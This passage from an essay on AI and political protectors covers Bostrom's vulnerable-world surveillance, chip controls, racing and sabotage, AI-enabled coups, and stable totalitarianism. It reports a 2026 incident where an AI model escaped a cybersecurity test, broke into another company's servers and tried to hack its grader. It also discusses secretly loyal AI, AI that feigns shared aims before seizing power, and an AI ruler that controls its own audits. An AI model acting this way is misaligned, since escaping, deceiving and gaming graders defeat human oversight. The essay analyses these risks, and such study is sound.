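The scheme would also harm innocent people. Bostrom imagines another extreme measure, in which a government locks up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, the world has about 8,300 of them, and jailing them all at that rate would also imprison 830,000 innocent people. That is less than half the number now in American prisons and jails. If the danger were real, many people would probably think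 this was justified.

If even one country lacked such policing, a plotter there could release a pandemic that killed billions of people worldwide. Bostrom therefore thinks some global authority would have to compel every state to take part, including those that object on privacy grounds. He notes that a superpower that dominated all other states could, in theory, compel them.

He has more reservations than people who cite him sometimes suggest. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives no verdict on whether the world should build any of this, and deliberately leaves most of the objections to others. But he warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a bad ideology captured a world government, it might be "game over for political progress". Surveillance could also make Type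 2a dangers worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states with firm control over their own people. His argument supports only the power to suppress what nearly everyone condemns.

Bostrom argues against waiting for clear evidence because a monitoring system takes years to build, while a new danger might give only hours or days of warning. The world could build the system early and leave it mostly unused. Doing so amounts to granting an emergency power before the emergency, and Bostrom himself calls it "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can see anything, but this safeguard would work only while those parties stayed independent of whoever ran the system.

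Replying to a draft of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. The urn metaphor cannot settle this disagreement because it provides no evidence about technologies not yet invented.

### Whether defence can keep up

More recent writers have tried to supply that evidence for AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that attackers have the advantage in the two areas that worry them most, biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure. A new pathogen keeps copying itself while scientists work on a cure. Power grids and water systems often run old software that operators cannot easily update, sometimes because the company that wrote it no longer exists, and an attacker needs only one flaw. The authors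 accept that defenders do much better with frequently updated software, such as web browsers. They propose sharing a technology widely if it favours defence and restricting it if it favours catastrophic attacks.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, broadly agrees about biology. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage.

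Critics of step 2 want to strengthen everyone's defences during the period before dangerous abilities become cheap. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, cities can test sewage for new diseases, and building owners can filter the air. None of these measures requires watching what individuals do all day.

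The usual reply is that defenders must block every route, while attackers can choose the weakest. Suppose there are ten separate ways to kill millions, and society has a 95 per cent chance of blocking each. The chance that all ten defences hold is only about 60 per cent. An attacker could also release two diseases at once, or use something the defences weren't designed to stop. Scientists have warned, for example, about "mirror bacteria", whose reversed molecules might let them evade the immune system entirely.

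That calculation assumes each defence works against only one threat, but one defence can block several routes of attack. Clean air, for example, protects against airborne viruses nobody has seen before. Attackers can also do less harm than they intend. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. AI might have helped the cult kill more, which is the point of step 1, but the cult would still have had to make and spread the weapon.

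Step 2 is probably true of some engineered diseases for at least some years. A single exception is enough to make the world vulnerable, but it doesn't justify watching everyone. If biology is the exception, governments can start by monitoring biological work. Bostrom himself suggests letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everybody else, and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories.

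### How fast the means spread

The number of people with access matters more than how murderous they are. If each person with the means has a chance *q* of using them, and *n* people have them, then

$$\text{chance of at least one attack} = 1-(1-q)^n$$

Suppose *q*, the chance that any one person attacks, is one in a million. The chance of at least one attack is then 0.1 per cent among a thousand people and 63 per cent among a million, and among ten million an attack is almost certain. Threatening punishment lowers *q*, but it does little to deter someone who is willing to die.

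Supporters of a central authority want it to act early because they expect dangerous AI systems to become cheaper to train. Suppose such a system costs a billion dollars to train, and better methods cut the cost by a factor of ten each year. It will cost a million dollars after three years and a thousand after six. At first the authority needs to watch only a few companies, but after six years it has to watch anybody with a good computer. Waiting longer makes the authority more intrusive and less likely to work.

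Hendrycks and colleagues accept that dangerous AI must not spread, but think existing states can limit its spread. They would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be, and chips could report their location or stop working unless regularly reauthorised. AI companies would have to protect their models from theft and screen for malicious users.

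Such controls are far less intrusive than a camera around every neck, but they work only while dangerous AI needs many chips. In the example above, they would give society a few years to prepare. If costs halved each year, the same fall from a billion dollars to a thousand would take about 20 years, which might be long enough to build good defences. Step 5 therefore depends heavily on how fast dangerous AI gets cheaper compared with how fast society can prepare.

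### A coalition of democracies

States can fear both terrorists' AI and each other's. Amodei expects AI will soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent. In June 2026 he proposed that democracies form a coalition to stay ahead.

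Members of the coalition would share AI chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would defend one another with AI, coordinate their safety rules, and spread AI's benefits faster, for instance by agreeing on how to approve new medicines. Amodei wants to make joining steadily more attractive and staying out less so. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

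This protector would be much weaker than Bostrom's. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and would have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei suggests several limits on what governments may do:

- Fully autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislatures, perhaps through an off switch that a court or legal panel controls.
- Governments should not use such weapons at home, including for policing.
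- Governments should lose the ability to get round privacy law by buying people's data in bulk from companies.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

He thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and wants checks on both. His proposed regulator could block a dangerous AI model, but only because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three.

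These are real limits, and Hobbes would have rejected most of them. But Amodei doesn't say who would decide that a member had broken the rules, or what the others could do if the offender were the United States. A member could legally leave but might lose its supply of chips. The Nizam of Hyderabad found that a protector's terms can worsen once leaving becomes impractical.

The coalition also changes the bargain for countries that stay out. Sharing its benefits lowers *P* for those who join, while denying chips to adversaries leaves them weaker. Some of the danger an outsider fears would then come from the coalition itself, and by Tilly's test that part of the arrangement looks more like a racket. Amodei's main reason for the coalition, however, is that autocracies with powerful AI would threaten other countries anyway. (His company would also have AI to sell to its members.)

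### Racing, trust and sabotage

A country that wants to protect others with AI may first have to win a race to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The case for racing assumes that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants both assumptions and argues that the race would still defeat its own purpose.

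A rival that saw such a system coming would have good reason to attack before it was finished, because the rival's nuclear weapons might not deter anyone afterwards. If the project survived, its builders could lose control of a system stronger than every army. A lead that large would probably require very sudden progress, leaving little time to work out how to control the system. If the builders kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so a coup against the democracy they had meant to defend would become more likely.

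They conclude that governments are in a trust dilemma, where each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* should hold back too when

$$10p \ge 2p + (1-p)$$

which means when *p* is at least one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Inspections could therefore miss a lot and still be good enough. Katzke and Futerman add that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, because today's methods require enormous data centres.

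The result depends on how much a government thinks it would gain by winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the government would need to be at least 50 per cent confident in its rival. If it were worth more than 10, the government would race whatever its rival did. In another example in the paper, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds the system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. That example leaves out the risks of war and a coup, and whether to race depends largely on how seriously one takes them.

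Katzke and Futerman cite an earlier essay in which Amodei called for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". Their objection applies less clearly to his 2026 coalition, because they distinguish a general lead in technology from a race to superintelligence. That distinction might not reassure a Chinese general who read about the Marines and the swordsmen.

Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a single winner, because they expect rivals to sabotage any country that gets close. A rival might start by spying, then secretly damage the AI's training, attack the data centre's power or cooling, and, as a last resort, bomb it. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of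 the nuclear age. To keep it stable, they propose that countries build data centres far from cities and agree on what each side would regard as an escalation. AI inspectors might eventually check a site and report only whether it was following the rules.

In this arrangement, several protectors check one another, much like Hobbes's kings with their weapons pointed at each other. The arrangement does not deal with terrorists, who are harder to deter, so the strategy also includes the controls on chips. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore accept most of steps 1 to 4 but deny that the protector has to be a single authority.

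The two papers expect much the same behaviour but disagree about whether it would keep the peace. Katzke and Futerman treat an attack on a rival's data centres as a likely way for a great war to start, while Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of such attacks would prevent one. The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly reassuring, because nuclear deterrence works when nobody fires, whereas a country might have to sabotage its rivals' projects repeatedly to keep them from getting ahead, and each attempt could go wrong. Hendrycks and his co-authors see the standoff as a way to gain time for inspections and agreements, and do not expect it to last for decades.

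### A simulated Leviathan

No one has tried a world authority of this kind, but researchers have tested a small version of Hobbes's story with AI agents. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put nine agents in a simple world, all run by GPT-3.5, an early language model from OpenAI. Each agent began with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Every day it could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. It remembered the last 30 events it had taken part in.

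An agent facing a robber could fight or concede. If it conceded, the robber became its permanent superior, free to take its goods but expected to protect it from others. In all four of the basic runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler, which took 21 days in the run the researchers describe. They then varied the settings and compared behaviour before and after a ruler emerged across 85 runs:

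| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Offers to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |

No agent gave anything away. Agents with shorter memories took longer to submit, and those that remembered only one day took more than 90 days on average or never submitted.

The rules account for much of this apparent success for Hobbes. An agent could never withdraw its submission, and when it conceded, its subordinates went with it. Each concession by an independent agent therefore reduced the number of independent agents by one, and nothing could increase that number, so after eight concessions there had to be a single ruler. The agents' choices affected only whether and how quickly this happened. Subordinates also had no right to resist robbery by a superior, which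 helps explain why resistance almost vanished.

The instructions pushed in the same direction. They told agents to be self-centred and suspicious, to rob when they ran short of food, and to concede only after losing many times to the same opponent. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a survey of such simulations, cites the experiment as evidence that agents can cooperate "even without pre-defined social scripts", but these instructions were close to a script. GPT-3.5's training data also presumably included a good deal about Hobbes. Dai and colleagues are more careful than the survey, and say their simulation is a thought experiment that does not describe any real society.

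Later researchers have mostly built different societies instead of repeating this one, so their work does not show how reliable the result is. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) notes that the slow emergence of authority has been little studied. In Emergence World, a newer simulation, agents live in a town for weeks of simulated time and can vote, make laws and commit crimes. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a town of Grok agents lost all ten within four days amid extreme violence. A town of Gemini agents kept all ten, though it was also violent, and a town of GPT-5-mini agents lost all ten with little violence. If the choice of model makes this much difference, the behavior of nine copies of GPT-3.5 is a poor guide to how other AI systems would behave, let alone people.

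### Living under the winner

The agents in *Artificial Leviathan* could not reconsider, and people under a monopoly on advanced AI might not be able to either. Suppose the American and Chinese governments take over their leading AI companies and agree to stop anyone else from building dangerous systems, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They use their lead to control the supply of chips and the design of all future AI. This might prevent the attacks in steps 1 to 4, but it would also leave a few officials with lasting power over everyone else.

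Someone who thinks defence is hopeless may find even this acceptable. If AI made the world a hundred times richer, the rulers could give everybody today's standard of living with 1 per cent of the world's output. Only some of them would need to care about other people, and only slightly. Once they had locked away the dangerous technology, they could let the rest of AI develop freely. Building basic rights into the system before anyone gained such power would be better still.

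This defence of step 6 assumes that the rulers' small amount of goodwill would last. People behave decently partly because they need one another, and because others can object when they behave badly. Rulers whom nobody can challenge don't face that pressure, and their position attracts people who want power for its own sake. Even well-meaning rulers could come to justify terrible acts as necessary for safety.

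Another objection applies even if the rulers behave well. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave who has a kind master. On this view *P* includes the harm of living at someone else's mercy, which the rulers cannot remove by being generous. A coalition of many governments would be better than a single company or country, but if it took power quickly, most of the world's people would still have had no say.

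Having several AI projects would spread power and let each project limit the others, provided they did not collude. It would also create more opportunities for an accident or theft. If each project had a 2 per cent chance a year of letting a dangerous system out, five projects would carry a combined risk of almost 10 per cent. Governments could later merge the five if the risk proved too high and a disaster had not already happened. But a single project that nobody could challenge would have little reason to split itself up.

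## How advanced AI could free a protector from its subjects

Advanced AI could weaken several restraints on protectors. Even a ruler whom nobody can vote out needs enough people willing to fight for him, staff his offices and pay taxes. Ferdinand Marcos fell after part of his army deserted him, and Bashar al-Assad fell when most of his soldiers went home. That need for willing subjects limited what earlier protectors could take. Subjects were also safer when they could compare their ruler with neighboring rulers, or escape to them.

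### Soldiers and officials

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state. They have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking. They estimate that by 2030 a developer could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person.

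A coup normally needs soldiers who obey, and in established democracies most would refuse, partly because they expect others to refuse too. Robots built to obey one commander would remove that obstacle. The commander wouldn't have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

Forethought describes three ways a leader could escape his dependence on other people:

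- **Open loyalty.** A head of state commands the army, so he has a respectable reason to demand that its AI obey him. In one fictional scenario, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. The robots therefore carry out some illegal orders.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company replaces his engineers with AI that obeys him, and has it make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until it reaches systems that the army buys.
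- **Exclusive access.** A developer keeps its strongest AI from the public because it is dangerous. A few executives or officials can still use it, and they can out-plan everybody else.

Civil servants restrain a ruler by delaying orders, interpreting them narrowly or leaking them to a journalist. Governments also have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. A president with unlimited AI officials could enforce every minor rule against his opponents and ignore his friends' offences.

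Davidson and his co-authors don't expect any of this to happen automatically. They think armies will be cautious and many people will insist on AI that follows the law. But they expect the caution to weaken in a crisis, when an army fears a rival is getting ahead, or when a pandemic gives a head of state emergency powers. In another of their scenarios, a president secretly attacks his own country's infrastructure and blames a foreign power. Frightened subjects might therefore approve machines that let their ruler govern without their support.

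### Taxpayers and workers

Hobbes thought a king had no reason to ruin his subjects, because his wealth came from them. Forethought compares income from AI with income from oil, which tends to make governments less accountable by reducing their reliance on taxes from citizens.

Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 90 of it from people's work and 10 from AI companies. A general strike that stops half of that work would cost it 45. If the proportions were reversed, the same strike would cost it 5. If robots also did the strikers' jobs, the strike might cost it nothing.

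Workers would then lose a way to resist that needs no weapons and works even against a government with a loyal army. A government might still want prosperous citizens for other reasons, such as pride or affection, but it would no longer need them for revenue.

### What counts as extreme concentration

Many companies and governments are already powerful, so researchers need criteria for when AI has made the problem different in kind. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) sets three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire great power, they use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

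In the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value, and three companies controlled more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures relate only to the first condition. Customers, courts and governments can still resist those companies.

The third condition separates a bad decade from a permanent change. Most of the ways in which Stead and Hobbs think power could become entrenched correspond to something that restrained rulers in the past:

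| What restrained rulers | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Generals, spies and senior officials could depose them | AI carries out the ruler's orders directly |
| They needed people to work, fight and enforce the law | AI and robots do these jobs |
| Rival countries could overtake or defeat them | A lead in AI keeps growing |
| They died, and societies' values changed | AI keeps applying the old values |

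They add that a society could come to depend on an AI system so completely that it could not afford to switch it off.

In the earlier comparison, entrenchment makes *C*, the cost of removing the protector, enormous. Subjects then have reason to put up with him however badly he treats them, even if they fear nobody else. Their obedience is therefore no longer evidence that they get anything in return.

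### When the ruler needs nobody's support

The earlier illustration of Debs's model, in which a ruler can tax people more when he needs fewer supporters, extends to a ruler who needs none. The third column shows the highest tax the ruler can charge if he gets people to care twice as much about their disagreement with the other side.

| Share of citizens the ruler needs | Highest tax | Highest tax after stirring up division | Gain from stirring up division |
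|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 30% | 20 | 28 | 8 |
| 10% | 44 | 76 | 32 |
| Just above zero | 62 | 112 | 50 |
| Zero | Whatever people have | Whatever people have | 0 |

Fear becomes more valuable to the ruler as his support base shrinks, but it becomes worthless once he needs no supporters. A ruler who needs even a handful can tax only as much as they will put up with, which depends on how much they fear his replacement. If he needs none, that limit on the tax disappears.

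Debs wrote about human rulers and did not consider a base of zero, so the last row is an inference. It depends on the machines never failing or changing sides. In practice, a ruler would probably still need a few engineers, who could be as dangerous to him as a palace guard. However, Forethought argues that a ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped with his coup.

People deciding whether to accept a protector would therefore have to consider how he would treat them both before and after he stops needing them. While he needs them, he has to offer something better than life without him. Afterwards he no longer has to, and they can't withdraw their consent, as the Nizam of Hyderabad found. A generous offer made while he needs them is therefore very weak evidence of how he will treat them later.

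### Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup

Forethought wants developers and governments to agree on rules for using AI, enforce them technically, and make sure that several independent groups can check one another. It is frank about the difficulties:

| Safeguard | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups | In a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about what is legal |
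| Divide command of military AI, so that nobody controls enough of it for a coup | Armies may rush deployment when they fear an enemy |
| Use several developers' AI to build military systems | One developer may be far ahead of the others |
| Have outsiders audit AI for secret loyalties | The auditors may have weaker AI than the developer, or too little access to its data and code |
| Share advanced AI widely | Some abilities are too dangerous to release |

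It also recommends security that senior executives cannot bypass, and records of how a company's staff use its AI. Governments should oversee weapons research and avoid combining all advanced AI work in one project unless this is needed to reduce other risks.

Most of these measures try to recreate restraints that human cooperation used to provide automatically. A robot that refuses an illegal order serves the same purpose as a soldier with a conscience, and an auditor with access to the training data can partly fill the role of a whistleblower.

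One argument against sharing AI widely is that attackers would have the advantage if everyone had access to it. As a compromise, Forethought proposes that when an ability is too dangerous for the public, many people inside the company, its auditors, the legislature and the executive should still have it. This would give terrorists little help and make it harder for a president or chief executive to monopolise the technology, but more people could leak it.

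Forethought argues that a leader planning to seize power could not remove all the safeguards first on his own. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. Forethought also expects many potential plotters to be opportunists who would never go looking for a chance to seize power. That is plausible, so even a safeguard that a leader could remove could prevent some coups.

Its other reply is that even powerful leaders should support safeguards while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This is less convincing, because a president or the head of the leading AI company already knows that he has a better chance than most people.

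In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) treat a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI itself. They want data centres and the chip industry spread across several democracies, and they want many parties to keep their access to the best AI. They warn that agreements to share power may be possible only before AI progress speeds up sharply, while the parties still need one another.

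### A protector with no rivals

Some restraints come from outside a ruler's territory. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian governments had been short-lived by nature or by luck. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became less repressive after Mao.

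Caplan thought the later leaders softened largely because they could see a better system elsewhere. According to excerpts that Econlib (2005) published, a totalitarian government lasts only if each new leader believes in it, but while freer countries exist, it has to let future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind. What those leaders learn may destroy their faith.

A totalitarian government of the whole world would escape this dilemma. Bryan Caplan said in an interview that it would have no richer neighbours to embarrass it and no stronger armies to fear (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Economist Bryan Caplan thinks education is mostly pointless showing off*). He thought it might last 1,000 or even 10,000 years. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not "vote with their feet", because there would be nowhere to go.

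Caplan's argument directly challenges the case for a central authority. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he sees fascism and communism as movements that told people they faced a grave danger, and that only great sacrifice and total control could overcome it. He worries that a threat such as engineered pandemics could persuade governments to unite and watch everyone. He would rather protect individual liberties, teach people about past totalitarian governments, and keep countries separate. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, partly disagrees because it thinks some global dangers require closer cooperation.

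Being able to compare their government with others protects subjects less than Caplan's argument suggests. North Korea's ruling family has stayed in power for more than 75 years beside a much richer South Korea. A regime's survival seems to depend on whether the people at the top lose faith in it, and a ruler can keep a few dozen people loyal in other ways. Subjects of a world government could also compare it with the past, since they might remember something better for a generation or two.

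Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. A later edition of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both numbers are guesses, and they don't measure quite the same thing.

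The later edition also explains how AI might solve the problem of succession. A dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and the police and instruct it to keep pursuing his goals after his death. Engineers could use error correction to stop those goals from drifting. Caplan had called anything that solved the succession problem the great technological danger and world government the great political one, and an AI monopoly could bring about both.

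### New enemies or none

Caplan has also argued that totalitarian governments survive by making their subjects afraid of foreigners. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 5*, a 2021 discussion of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, he agrees with Orwell that being at war makes people think it natural to hand all power to a small group. His historical example is Stalin, who blamed the people's suffering on foreign enemies. In Orwell's story, three tyrannical superstates keep one another in power by fighting, much as hostile ethnic groups help keep each other's leaders in power in Padró i Miquel's model.

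This fits awkwardly with his fear of a world government, which would have no foreigners to blame. Herb Kahler, a reader, argued on Econlib in 2005 that a would-be world dictator would lack an external enemy, the usual excuse for seizing extra powers. Another reader, John Alcorn, partly answered this in a comment on Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, where he noted that totalitarian governments also make people afraid of enemies at home.

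Hobbes would have agreed that fear of one another outlasts fear of foreigners. A world government set up to stop terrorists from making plagues would have an ideal internal enemy, because it could never show that the last plotter was gone. If years passed without an attack, officials could say the surveillance was working.

Whether such a protector would need an enemy depends on how much it still needed people's help. If human police, engineers and informers kept it in power, it would have a strong motive to keep them frightened. If machines did all that work, it could let the fear fade, or keep it alive because frightened people are easier to manage. This is an inference from the models of human rulers, and nobody has observed either case. If it is right, an end to official warnings could mean either that the danger had passed or that the protector had stopped caring what people thought.

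### An AI system as the protector

The protector might eventually be an AI system. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could leave one in charge. Forethought mentions a less deliberate route, in which plotters use AI that only pretends to share their aims and later takes power from them. People could also hand over control voluntarily because they trusted the system more than they trusted one another.

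An AI protector would need electricity, chips and repairs, but no palace, heirs or favourites, so it might take very little rent. Its treatment of people would depend on its goals, and if those were slightly wrong, there might be no succession at which people could correct them.

A protector could also use advanced AI to control what people knew about the danger. Stead and Hobbs warn that whoever controls the AI that people rely on for information could shape their beliefs by censoring information, persuading them or choosing what to show them. In one Forethought scenario, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the army uses and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has already succeeded.

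Both warnings concern people who use AI. If the AI itself ruled, it could write the threat assessment, the news reports about the threat and the audit that confirmed the assessment. Independent checks, which made warnings far more reliable in the earlier example, would achieve little if the inspectors got their evidence from the system they were inspecting. People might not even be able to work out how often the AI had been wrong.

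The same abilities could make an AI protector easier to check than a government. Engineers might be able to examine its reasoning, which nobody can do with a human general. It could also publish its evidence, since it would have no career to protect by withholding it. But subjects would need the skill to understand that evidence and access to at least one capable AI system that the protector did not control.

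### Would a secure ruler treat people well?

If a person rather than a machine held all this power, nothing would force them to be cruel. The hopeful view is that rulers have done most of their harm out of need, fear or ignorance. They took people's land and labour because they wanted the wealth. They killed rivals because losing power could mean death for themselves and their families. They caused famines they had not intended because their officials lied to them.

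A ruler with superior AI and no rivals would be free of all three pressures. He could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself, get honest advice whenever he asked, and spend centuries reconsidering his opinions. Having to compete for power corrupts rulers, the argument goes, and security should bring out the best in them because most people wish others more good than ill.

The best evidence against relying on a ruler's good character comes from rulers who treated different subjects differently. Leopold II was a constitutional king in Belgium, where he had to deal with a parliament. In the Congo, which he ruled as his private property until 1908, his agents used murder and mutilation to make people collect rubber, and probably millions died from violence, hunger and disease. The same man ruled both places, but the Congolese had almost no way to restrain him.

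Leopold forced people to work because he wanted rubber. A ruler with robots would not have that motive, but he would also lose one reason to keep people alive and healthy. American settlers had little use for Native Americans' labour, and drove them off land the settlers wanted. An AI-assisted ruler might have land to spare, but he could still want to impose a religion on us, or prefer to live among others instead.

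A ruler also might not get honest advice from an AI, because he would choose the AI himself, and people who seize power tend to choose advisers who agree with them. He might never ask whether he was wrong, particularly if he was comfortable. Before he became secure, he would have to get through a struggle for power, and he could do irreversible harm in those years. He would then feel the same fear and suspicion that, on the hopeful view, cause cruelty.

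No ruler has ever been that secure, so the disagreement cannot be settled from history. But the number of rulers matters even if the hopeful view is right about most people. Suppose one potential ruler in 20 would turn out to be cruel. With a single world ruler, there is a 5 per cent chance that everyone lives under a cruel one. With 50 rulers, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one is cruel, although on average only 5 per cent of them are. Victims of a cruel ruler might then escape, and other countries could shelter them or help to overthrow the ruler.

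The hopeful side's best reply is that 50 rulers with powerful AI might go to war, and that competition would push them to spend on weapons instead of people. A single ruler could be the better gamble if such a war would probably kill nearly everyone. But if the 50 could keep even an imperfect peace, people who accepted a single ruler would be giving up their only means of correcting a mistake.

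## Whether AI companies and governments gain from the dangers they warn about

Many of the most prominent warnings about advanced AI come from the companies that build it and the governments that want to lead in it. Critics accuse people such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of doing much the same thing as rulers who played up an enemy. This criticism combines four accusations, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

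| Accusation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The warning advertises the product | Customers or investors pay more after hearing it | Customers avoid a product they have heard is dangerous |
| It distracts from present harms | People who hear it care less about fraud, lost jobs or copyright | They worry about both |
| It wins rules that shut out competitors | The rules cost newcomers more than they cost the company proposing them | The rules exempt small companies and bind the proposer |
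| It sells defence against a danger the seller is creating | The seller's work adds to the danger, and the seller charges for relief | The danger would be just as great without the seller |

A company could gain in all four ways from an accurate warning that its chief executive sincerely believes, so claiming that it does is not the same as accusing it of exaggerating the threat.

### The call to slow down

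The dispute intensified greatly after Amodei called on AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He had changed his mind because of an accident at a competitor and because AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its own successors.

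In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

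He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. AI companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
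3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed within hours, according to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still thought a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission.

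### Advertising and blame

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks executives' warnings about AI also help sell it, whether or not anyone intends them to. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he wrote in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026).

This is plausible but hard to test, because it applies to every warning from anyone who sells something powerful. The timing of a warning doesn't settle the question. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June, around the time of an earlier Amodei essay and a major product release. But a company that is going public and releases new models every few months will have a filing or launch near almost any essay. A better test would compare sales and share prices before and after a warning, at companies that issued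 one and companies that didn't. Warnings could help or hurt a company's business. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular, and a bank deciding whether to let AI agents into its systems would probably be more hesitant after hearing that some had broken into another company's systems.

In *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, Atal Ahmadzai (2026) makes the harsher charge that corporations are deliberately spreading panic. He also thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" shifts blame from companies to machines. In the Hugging Face case, he would rather hear about flawed procedures, overambitious goals and weak regulation. His claim about motives rests mainly on a general view of how corporations behave. His complaint about blame is stronger, since people at OpenAI built the model, designed the test and ran it.

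Amodei's essay still gives companies some responsibility, because he says each of them should act as if the incident had happened to it. The political communication scholar David Karpf makes a more demanding proposal in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He suggests making AI companies legally liable when their products hack websites, and strictly enforcing that liability. A company that wanted machines to take the blame would oppose such a law. Amodei's five elements don't include liability, although a company can leave something off a list without opposing it.

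Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. People who read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence became more worried about that threat, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the accusation of distraction, at least for ordinary readers. Legislators have limited time, however, and a hearing about extinction could still displace one about copyright.

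### Experts outside the companies

The blogger Scott Alexander answered the critics in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He calls the stories about hype, distraction and captured regulators "clearly false", for three reasons.

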